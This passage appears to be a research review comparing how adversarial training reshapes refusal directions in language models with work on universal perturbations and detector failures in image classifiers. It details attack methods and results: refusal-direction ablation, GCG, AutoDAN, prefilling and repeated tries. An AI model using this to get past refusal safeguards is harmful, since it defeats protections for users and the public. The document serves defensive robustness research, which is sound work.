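Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained two versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer and the other with perturbations of the input embeddings. They then paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

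| Model | First component | Second component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal. But most of the increase is in the second component, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests also became less one-dimensional. The second component may not concern refusal, because the paired requests differ in subject as well as harmfulness (one pair matches a request for hacking code with a request for health tips). The researchers did not remove that component to see what it does.

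They removed the ordinary refusal direction (the difference in means at layer 14) and tested each model on 520 harmful requests. They also tried directions taken from the other models. The table shows how many requests each model still refused.

| Direction removed | Original model | Embedding perturbations | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model's | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
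| The LAT model's | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

When each model's own refusal direction is removed, the LAT model refuses least often, and the researchers conclude that LAT leaves a model more vulnerable to this attack. The evidence for that is weak, because chance could explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the refusal rates of the LAT model (13.7 to 20.1 percent) and the original (16.9 to 23.9 percent) overlap. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the interval for the difference is about −1 to 8 percentage points, which includes zero.

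An attacker also would not have to use each model's own direction. The LAT model's direction was the most effective against all three models. When that direction was removed from each model, the LAT model refused most often. The embedding-trained model's 38.1 percent refusal rate seems to reflect a poor attack using its own direction, since a more effective direction cut its refusals to 13.7 percent.

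The evidence is firmer that LAT produced a more effective direction to remove. Removing the LAT model's direction from the original model left a little over half as many refusals as removing the original model's own direction, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The original model must already have depended on something that its own difference in means only partly captured. Removing the direction still worked best at layer 14 in all three models, so LAT doesn't seem to have moved refusal to other layers.

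The study covers only one model, and the attack requires access to the activations. The researchers tested no text jailbreaks.

### R2D2 on Mistral-7B

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal throughout a training run, not only at its start and end. They used Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a 2024 method that perturbs the prompt text rather than the activations. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step, GCG improves eight of them with five search steps each, and the model learns to refuse the improved prompts while also training on ordinary conversation. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool gets about 110 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a standard attack.

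The researchers measured attack success by running one fixed set of GCG prompts against every checkpoint and generating new attacks against three of the checkpoints. They also counted refusals of safe prompts that sound harmful, and had people grade the answers to 60 harmless requests.

| Training step | Fixed GCG | New GCG | New AutoDAN | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
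| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At these checkpoints, attack success is zero only while the model refuses every safe test prompt. The model later becomes more useful, but the attacks start working again. At step 250, the model looks fairly secure against the fixed prompts, but new GCG prompts succeed about twelve times as often. R2D2 trains against GCG, so the model had not become robust even to the attack used in its training. GCG needs the model's gradients but changes only its prompt.

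R2D2 probably didn't cause the low helpfulness at step 500, because a comparison model trained only on ordinary conversations scored 21.7 percent. Fixed GCG prompts succeeded on 57.8 percent of requests to that comparison model. The researchers didn't generate new attacks against the comparison model, so we can't tell from the study how much R2D2 helps once the attacker adapts.

At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues also looked for the direction that best controlled refusal, considering only directions whose removal barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts. They found it in layer 23 or 24 through step 100. By step 250 it was in layer 0, the first layer, and had a much lower score for controlling refusal.

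Part of this move comes from the selection rule. Directions in late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, but they no longer qualified because removing them changed the model's behavior on safe prompts too much. The move doesn't explain robustness. In the comparison model, the best direction was already in an early layer by step 50, when fixed attacks succeeded on 50.5 percent of requests. That model's main refusal-related directions also rotated further over the whole run, by up to 53 degrees compared with 43 for R2D2.

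To test whether refusal had spread out, the researchers calculated an effective rank. They stacked the differences in means from many layers and token positions into a matrix, found its singular values $\sigma_i$, and computed

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The value is 1 when one component dominates and 2 when two components are equal. The measured value stayed near 1.24 throughout training, as it would if two components split the total about 94 to 6.

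This measure could easily miss spreading. At each layer and position, averaging combines every signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests into one vector, so a model with five independent triggers for refusal would still have only one difference in means. The result therefore shows that the average directions stayed similar across layers and positions, but the model could still have more than one way to refuse.

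Removing the chosen direction made the model refuse more, the opposite of what was expected. At step 500, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 25.0 to 0.3 percent, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8 to 36.4 percent. Removing three directions from that layer stopped all the attacks, but the model then refused 96.8 percent of safe prompts. The researchers conclude that a few dimensions control refusal and are closely tied to helpfulness. However, a direction whose removal causes refusals is not a refusal direction in the usual sense. It may help the model comply, or editing such an early layer may damage how the model reads the prompt. The researchers didn't test the removal of random directions, which could have helped separate these explanations.

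Together, the two studies give no evidence that adversarial training by itself makes refusal redundant. They also show that the change in geometry predicts robustness poorly. But neither study covers targeted LAT or ReFAT, because Abbas and colleagues tested untargeted LAT and R2D2 doesn't perturb activations.

### Whether the original direction still works

One direct way to test whether adversarial training moves the refusal direction is to remove the original model's direction from the trained model, then compare the result with removing a direction computed on the trained model itself. Xie and colleagues did this for several defenses. The table shows how often each removal produced harmful answers.

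| Model and training | Original direction removed | Recomputed direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no further training | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 87.5% | 91.0% |
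| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |

On Llama-2-7B, all three kinds of training moved refusal away from the original direction, and a new direction then worked much better than the original one. Ordinary refusal training was one of the three, so the shift is not specific to adversarial training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found the same with three other training methods. Applied to base models from three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods.

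In these results, targeted LAT barely moved the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, since the original direction worked nearly as well as the recomputed one. With circuit breakers on the same model, the recomputed direction was almost useless, but the original still worked on nearly half of requests. A defense therefore needs to be tested with both directions, because a researcher who tried only the recomputed one would have judged this model almost immune.

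### Training refusal to spread

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build redundancy deliberately. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from every layer and token position, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction in the retrained model, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, each activation becomes

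$$h' = h - QQ^{T}h$$

On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the final model raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. When each training round removed only the newest direction, removing all ten from the final model raised the rate to 97 percent. That model could return to earlier directions during training, so it never had to learn a way to refuse that didn't depend on any of the ten.

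The 1 percent result probably overstates the model's robustness, because training rewarded the model for refusing in just this situation. When Coalson and Hong searched the final model for one new direction and removed only that, the model gave harmful answers to 17.0 percent of requests. Removing this one direction therefore weakened refusal more than removing the ten old ones together, which suggests that refusal partly moved as well as spreading. Still, 17.0 percent is far below the 93.0 percent they got with the same kind of search on the original model.

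The spread-out model also resisted text attacks well. On Llama-3-8B, six attacks succeeded against it an average of 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for targeted LAT and 10.9 percent for the original model. The spread-out model answered 92 percent of 50 safe prompts that sound harmful, while the LAT model answered 60 percent. It had an advantage on these prompts because its training included others from the same collection.

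The researchers argue that jailbreaks fail on this model because none of them suppresses all the directions at once. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two directions by 53 to 58 percent but the next three by only 25 to 45 percent. However, nearly all of these attacks failed, and none was designed to suppress several directions, so the measurements can't show whether such an attack would work. In a test that tried 7,200 random variations of each prompt, spreading had no consistent advantage over LAT. On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded on 14 percent of requests with spreading and 20 percent with LAT, but on Gemma-2-2B the rates were 12 percent with spreading and 10 percent with LAT.

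Protection against prefilling varied by model. Averaged over five models and prefilled openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the training cut the success rate from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. The rate stayed at or below 5.5 percent on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but was still 83.5 to 87.5 percent on Llama-3-8B. The separate signals there may lose their influence once the answer opens with compliant text, a weakness that removing the directions doesn't reveal.

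The wording of refusals in the training data may affect how many directions refusal spreads across. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. Training a model to start its answer with a certain word pushes its final activations toward that word's output vector. If nearly all refusals start with the same word, the pushes are nearly parallel. Labunets measured their spread with the stable rank. For the first words of refusals, this equals one divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if 80 percent of refusals share their first word, and 4 if four first words are equally common.

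Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different words. With more first words, the activation differences spread over more dimensions, and removing one direction stopped fewer refusals. This suggests that varying the first words of refusals could be an easy addition to LAT or ReFAT, but Labunets did not use adversarial training or test removing several directions at once.

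### Conflicting results for targeted LAT and ReFAT

Three groups have removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B after targeted LAT, and they disagree about whether the training helped.

| Study | Harmful answers before LAT | After LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Coalson and Hong | 92.0% | 51.5% |

The groups used different test requests and may have selected their directions differently. A lower result can mean a more robust model or a less effective direction. The 91.0 percent figure is the most informative of the three because it shows that at least one direction still disables most refusals.

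Coalson and Hong also found large differences between models. Removing the direction produced harmful answers to 91.0 percent of requests on Gemma-2-2B before LAT and 56.5 percent after. The rate fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 60.0 percent to zero on Gemma-2-9B. LAT may have made refusal redundant in the last two models, or it may have moved refusal somewhere they didn't find. A second method of finding directions also failed on those two models, which slightly favors redundancy.

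The main evidence for ReFAT is still Yu and colleagues' own result of 10.4 percent. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. The closest substitute, Xie and colleagues' version with recomputed directions, did badly, but a faulty training run may have been the cause.

Removing these directions requires access to a model's activations, so these results matter for text attacks only if a prompt can weaken the same directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that GCG can find such prompts for ordinary models. None of these before-and-after studies reports a text attack aimed at a direction found in an adversarially trained model.

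## Universal perturbations in image classifiers and attempts to train them away

Researchers were trying to train a shared weakness out of image classifiers before they began working on LAT. In 2016, one group found that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph could make a classifier change its label. They traced the effect to directions that many images share. Later researchers similarly traced refusal to a direction that many requests share. Several groups then trained classifiers against such patterns and attacked the trained classifiers with both new shared patterns and perturbations made for individual images.

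### The 2016 discovery

Attackers usually compute an adversarial perturbation for one particular image. A universal perturbation works on most images without any adjustment. Let $k(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation small by bounding its norm. With $p = 2$, the bound limits the vector's length, and with $p = \infty$, it limits the largest change to any single pixel value. The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate, which is the share of natural images whose label changes. If $\delta = 0.2$, the perturbation must change the label of at least 80 percent of images.

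Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such patterns for six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of about 250, which people can hardly see. Their search went through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to change an image's label, the search added the smallest extra change that would, then shrank the pattern back within the limit. They tested each finished pattern on 50,000 other images, using both the network it was computed for and the other five.

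| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

An attacker could therefore fool a network without access to it by computing a pattern on another network. The attacker would also need little data, since a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of new images.

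Each network has many universal perturbations. The researchers produced five for GoogLeNet by changing the order of the training images, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A defense that blocked one would not necessarily affect the others.

Later attacks were stronger. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that fools VGG-16 on 97.4 percent of images, compared with 78.3 percent for the original method. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) presents an attack that optimizes the model and the training images as well as the pattern.

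### Why one pattern fools so many images

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its output switches from one label to another. For each image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that reaches this surface. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is a normal to the boundary near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled the normals for many images to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

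$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|}\right]$$

The singular values of $N$ show how many dimensions the normals effectively occupy. For example, three images with the normals (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) give singular values of about 1.51, 0.85 and 0, so the normals all lie in a plane and point mostly along the first axis. If each image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, the vector (1.25, 0, 0) reaches or crosses all three boundaries, because its dot products with the normals are 1.25, 1 and 1. A vector of the same length along the third axis reaches none of them.

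On CaffeNet, the singular values of the matrix of normals fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random vectors fell slowly. The normals therefore lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer than the image space's roughly 150,000 dimensions. To test whether this subspace matters, the researchers drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. Adding it to new images fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10 percent, and an optimized universal perturbation on 85 percent.

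So the shared weakness is a region with many directions an attacker can use, similar to the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in language models.

### Flat and curved boundaries

The follow-up paper *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that universal perturbations must exist under either of two sets of assumptions. Both sets assume, for simplicity, that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary.

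The first result assumes that the boundary near each image is roughly flat, or at least no farther away than a flat surface would be. It also assumes that the normals lie almost entirely in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, with at least a share $1-\eta$ of each normal's length inside it. Then some vector $v$ changes the label of at least $1-\delta$ of the images when an attacker either adds it or subtracts it, and its length is at most

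$$\|v\| \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\eta)}$$

Random noise has to grow with the square root of the full number of dimensions to have the same effect, so a small $m$ makes the classifier much easier to fool. The flat model doesn't fully explain real networks, though. The researchers note that $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes. With $m = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0$, the formula guarantees that a universal perturbation exists only at about 260 times the distance to the boundary. The 2016 measurements on ImageNet imply that real universal perturbations were about 40 times that distance.

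The second result assumes that the boundary curves around the images. For example, the nearest boundary point might be 1 unit above an image. If the boundary is a flat horizontal line, moving the image sideways never reaches it. If the boundary is part of a circle of radius 13 that encloses the image, moving 5 units to either side reaches it. With a radius of 5, moving 3 units is enough. Sharper curvature therefore lets smaller sideways moves reach the boundary.

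The theorem requires a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which, for nearly every image, the boundary curves this way along most directions, with a strength of at least $\kappa$. It needs no assumption about the normals. It guarantees a universal perturbation that changes labels without any choice of sign, with a length of at most

$$\|v\| \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

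The fooling rate is at least $1-\delta-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature. With $m = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, raising $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers the bound from about 45 to about 14.

The proof draws random vectors from the subspace, so it predicts that most such vectors will be universal perturbations. The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on tiny images in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). They used 100 images to find the most curved directions. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of new images. The 2016 search needed at least 2,000 images to fool the network about as often.

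### Training against the patterns

In the 2016 study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by retraining the network. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half the images. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 percent, down from 93.7 percent. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate rose to 80.0 percent, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2 percent.

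A possible explanation, based on the curved-boundary result, is that ten patterns cover only a few of the directions in the vulnerable subspace, so an attacker can choose a direction they don't cover.

Two groups had much more success in 2018 by updating the perturbations continually during training. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) split each training batch into small groups of images and compute one perturbation for each group. A perturbation shared by 64 images must exploit something the images have in common, but it takes no more computation than 64 separate ones. They then train the network to label the perturbed images correctly.

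The researchers measured robustness as the smallest limit on pixel changes at which they could find a universal perturbation that made the network misclassify 75 percent of images. On CIFAR-10, that limit was 14.9 for the undefended network. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with a drop in accuracy from 93.3 to 89.9 percent. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the limit rose from 8.4 to about 15 with almost no drop in accuracy, or to 25.6 with a drop of about 5 percentage points.

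Ordinary adversarial training, with a separate perturbation for each image, did nearly as well as the shared method on CIFAR-10, with a limit only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. It also did better than two defenses designed for universal perturbations, the 2016 retraining and a method that trains on a growing pool of precomputed patterns. Training against a shared weakness therefore doesn't require finding the shared directions first, which is encouraging for versions of LAT that search for a new perturbation on each example.

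In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) use a single perturbation for the whole training run. Each time they adjust the network's weights, they take one step to make the perturbation more damaging to the current network. This takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, so they could apply it to all of ImageNet. A new universal attack cut the accuracy of an undefended AlexNet from 56.4 to 3.9 percent, but it cut the trained version's accuracy only from 49.5 to 42.0 percent. ResNet-101, a larger network, kept 74.4 percent accuracy under a universal attack after the training, compared with 7.2 percent without it.

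These attackers had full access to the trained networks, so the gains don't come from testing with perturbations made for earlier networks. Training can remove most of a shared weakness when pixel changes stay within a fixed limit.

### Robustness to attacks on individual images

A network that resists universal perturbations may still fail when an attacker adapts the perturbation to each image. Mummadi and colleagues compare the two threats through their worst-case losses over the same allowed set $S$:

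$$\max_{v \in S}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+v, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{v \in S} L(\theta, x+v, y)\Big]$$

The left side is the loss from the best universal perturbation, and the right side is the loss from the best perturbation for each image. The right side can't be smaller, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also use the same one every time. Robustness to image-specific attacks therefore implies robustness to universal ones of the same size, but the reverse does not hold.

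A universal perturbation may need to be much larger than perturbations chosen separately for each image. Suppose four images each have one vulnerable direction, all four directions are perpendicular, and a shift of 1 along an image's own direction changes its label. An attacker who chooses a separate shift for each image can change all four labels with perturbations of length 1. A single perturbation of length 1 applied to every image can change only one label, and changing all four requires a length of 2.

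Shafahi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Training | No attack | Universal attack | Image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Image-specific perturbations, one search step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Image-specific perturbations, seven search steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
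| Universal perturbation, sign-based updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal perturbation, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |

The last two networks differ only in the rule for updating the perturbation during training. They resist universal attacks equally well, but under image-specific attacks one keeps 17.2 percent accuracy and the other almost none. Even the network that best resisted image-specific attacks lost nearly half of its accuracy to them, although universal attacks barely affected it.

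Mummadi and colleagues found that training for one kind of robustness can reduce the other. They used street photographs from the Cityscapes collection and a network that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one specific street scene for any photograph. The table shows the smallest limit on pixel changes at which their attack made 95 percent of the labels match that scene.

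| Training | Image-specific attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared perturbations | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The two defended networks performed about equally well on unperturbed photographs. Training on shared perturbations gave almost twice as much protection against universal attacks as training on image-specific ones, but only about half as much against image-specific attacks. The researchers suggest that an image-specific perturbation can add misleading patterns and erase real features, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't erase features whose location varies between photographs, so training against it mainly teaches the network to ignore added patterns.

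### Whether a shared direction remains

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for shared directions after adversarial training. They computed an image-specific perturbation for each of many MNIST handwritten digits, put the perturbations in a matrix, and found its singular vectors. On an undefended network, the singular values fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36 percent of images. On an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and vectors chosen the same way fooled the network on 1.7 percent of images.

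The researchers conclude that the perturbations no longer share a direction. The slower fall in the singular values is better evidence for this than the fooling rates, because a network that resists every kind of perturbation would also have a low fooling rate. The boundaries between digits also changed shape. A flat surface closely fitted 38 of the 81 boundaries in the undefended network and none in the trained one.

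This study did not report how well image-specific attacks worked on its trained network. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results only partly fill that gap because they come from a different network and a harder set of images. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training can make the vulnerable directions vary more between images, so that no single perturbation works on most of them, while many images remain vulnerable to a perturbation made specifically for them.

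For a defense against jailbreaks, the equivalent outcome would be a model with no shared direction for an attacker to suppress, but with a different effective jailbreak for many requests. Attacks would take more work, because an attacker would have to search again for each request instead of reusing one template. But the defense would not be durable, because attackers who did that search would still succeed.

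### Whether the classifier needs its vulnerable directions

Training against a direction could also harm a classifier that relies on that direction to classify ordinary images. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that classifiers do rely on such directions. They found directions in image space that raise or lower a particular class's score almost regardless of the image. For example, adding a mild pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer makes one network label it a frog.

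They then kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen set of directions. In many cases, the network classified nearly as well as before with only the directions where the boundary curved most, which made up a small part of the image space. The flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations from several methods also lay mostly in the strongly curved directions. The researchers conclude that a defense can't suppress a network's response to these directions without losing accuracy.

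The researchers illustrated the problem with a defense that shrinks each image to 100 pixels on a side and enlarges it again, which discards fine detail. The defense lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8 to 48.1 percent. It also reduced the fooling rate of perturbations made for the original network from 100 to 41.7 percent. But when the researchers made the same perturbations ten times as large, still only about 1.5 percent of a typical image's length, the fooling rate rose to 88.3 percent.

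The later training results limit this conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues raised accuracy under universal attack from 9.2 to 91.8 percent and lost only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images. Jetley and colleagues studied networks without adversarial training, and retraining can change how a network uses the same features. Mummadi and colleagues saw signs of such a change, since their undefended network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, while their adversarially trained networks gave a much wider variety. They recommend repeating Jetley and colleagues' analysis on defended networks.

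Language models seem to face a similar trade-off, except that they refuse too often instead of losing accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the more often training removed the refusal direction, the more often the model refused harmless requests. Jetley and colleagues' argument could explain this. If the model normally uses that direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, training without it forces the model to rely on other cues, which may separate the two less well.

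### How the comparison applies to language models

Several of the training methods have rough counterparts in language models.

| Image classifiers | Closest counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| One pattern that fools the network on most images | One suffix that jailbreaks most requests |
| The subspace that contains most normals | The refusal direction, or a cone of such directions |
| Training on a fixed pool of patterns | DeepRefusal, which removes a fixed direction |
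| Training on one continually updated pattern | ReFAT, which keeps recomputing the direction it removes |
| Training on a separate perturbation for each image | LAT, which searches on each example |

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that updating the perturbation during training works better than fixing it in advance. Xie and colleagues compared fixed and recomputed refusal directions, but their results don't settle whether the same is true for language models.

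In two of the three tests on Llama-3-8B, LAT barely protected against removing the shared refusal direction. Based on the image results, we would also expect it to protect against this, because it trains on a separate perturbation for each example. But the inequality between the two kinds of robustness applies only when both attackers choose from the same set of perturbations, and removing the refusal direction everywhere goes beyond the limited shifts that LAT trains on.

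A more basic difference is that a universal perturbation is in the input, while the refusal direction is in a model's activations. An attacker can add the perturbation directly to an image, but a text attacker can change activations only indirectly. Because all the networks read the same pixels, one pattern can also transfer between them. Finally, a universal perturbation is a single attack that works on many images, whereas the argument for LAT is that many different attacks have the same effect.

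Training in latent space could therefore be more efficient, since one perturbation of the activations might represent many texts. But defenders have to guess which activations text can produce, whereas with images they can search the same set of pixel changes that the attacker uses.

A shared direction is also less surprising in refusal than in image classification. For a linear classifier with two classes, all normals to the boundary are parallel, so the same direction works for every input. Refusing or complying is close to a two-way choice. If a model makes that choice with a roughly linear test on its activations, it will have a shared direction even if jailbreaks affect the test in many unrelated ways. So finding a shared direction is weak evidence that jailbreaks can affect the test in only one way.

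### A geometric account of universal text attacks

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues applied geometric ideas to text in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023). They studied universal triggers, short strings of mostly meaningless words that change a model's output on many inputs. Finding a trigger requires the model's gradients, but anyone who can send the model text can then use it. On DistilBERT, a small model they used to classify reviews as positive or negative, a ten-token trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 to 0.4 percent.

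The researchers suggest that a trigger makes a model write offensive text by acting like a vector in the part of its representation space that holds such text, so that the model continues as if it had read a meaningful offensive prompt. They tested this on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They averaged the final-layer activations over each text's tokens, reduced the number of dimensions, and compared distances. The trigger was closer to the offensive text used to find it, and to other offensive text, than to sentences on other subjects.

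The test may have detected the trigger's topic instead of its harmful effect. The anti-vaccination and flat-Earth triggers were also close to sentences that support vaccination or deny that the Earth is flat, and the model sometimes responded with such sentences. The distances also depend on a dimensionality reduction method that the researchers treat with caution.

This account has little bearing on the refusal direction. GPT-2 wasn't trained to refuse, so a trigger has no refusal to overcome. The proposed mechanism also pushes the model toward a particular kind of content, whereas the argument for LAT is about the loss of a signal that would have stopped the answer. An attack on a chat model could do both, but ReFAT trains only against the loss of the signal.

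### Free text and useful answers

Image defenses succeed partly because attacks are only allowed to change pixels by a limited amount. Mummadi and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 networks still failed under larger universal perturbations, but some of those perturbations hid the object so completely that a person couldn't identify it either. A wrong label matters less when the attack has to make the image unrecognizable to cause it.

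Text attacks have no comparable limit, because a jailbreak can change or add many tokens and still leave the request clear enough for the model to answer. A small change in activations also doesn't correspond to a small change in text, so the size limit in LAT doesn't describe what a text attacker can do. The strongest results on images concern a set of perturbations that researchers can define exactly, and nobody has a similar definition for jailbreaks.

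Jailbreaks are harder than image attacks in one respect, because a jailbreak needs a coherent answer that helps with the harmful request, while any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier. A perturbation that merely disrupts the model's computation is useless to the attacker. Defenders of language models can therefore let the attack get past the refusal and make the answer incoherent, as circuit breakers do. This defense has no direct equivalent in image classification.

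The advantage shrinks if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a useful answer, 60 attempts produce at least one about 95 percent of the time.

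## How defenses against adversarial images fared under adaptive attack

Universal perturbations are one way to make an adversarial image, which is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial images in general. Several groups later designed new attacks for individual published defenses. Nearly all the defenses failed, including some that, like the argument for LAT, relied on different attacks having the same effect inside the network. Adversarial training was the main exception.

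### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. A detector tries only to flag an adversarial image, not to label it correctly. Six did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. An attacker who had full access and designed the attack for the detector could evade all ten, and on CIFAR-10 could do so with changes too small for a person to see.

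Several of the detectors used the classifier's activations. One attached a second network to the classifier's inner layers and caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81 percent while wrongly flagging 28 percent of ordinary images. An attack designed against this detector evaded it completely, with image changes about a third larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

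Another detector was based on the assumption that adversarial images produce unusual activations in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of adversarial images produced more typical activations than the images they were made from.

A third detector worked on handwritten digits because standard attacks changed the border pixels, which are almost always black in ordinary digit images. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and ordinary images disappeared. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates the two. A property that many attacks share can come from the dataset or the attackers' habits. The similarity between jailbreak vectors may likewise partly reflect the extra text that most jailbreaks add.

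### Gradient masking

Most attacks on images follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes that gradient useless to an attacker, but fooling the classifier still takes no larger a change to the image than before. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, which makes the defense look strong.

For example, suppose a classifier reduces each image to one number and labels the image correctly if that number is below 3. One image is at 2.2, and the attacker may change the number by up to 1. Without a defense, the gradient points upward and an attack that follows it soon reaches 3. Suppose a defense first rounds the number down to a whole number. Small changes leave the rounded value at 2, so the gradient is zero and the same attack never changes the image. But the classifier still mislabels the image at 3, and an attacker who tries a few values at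 random will find one that works.

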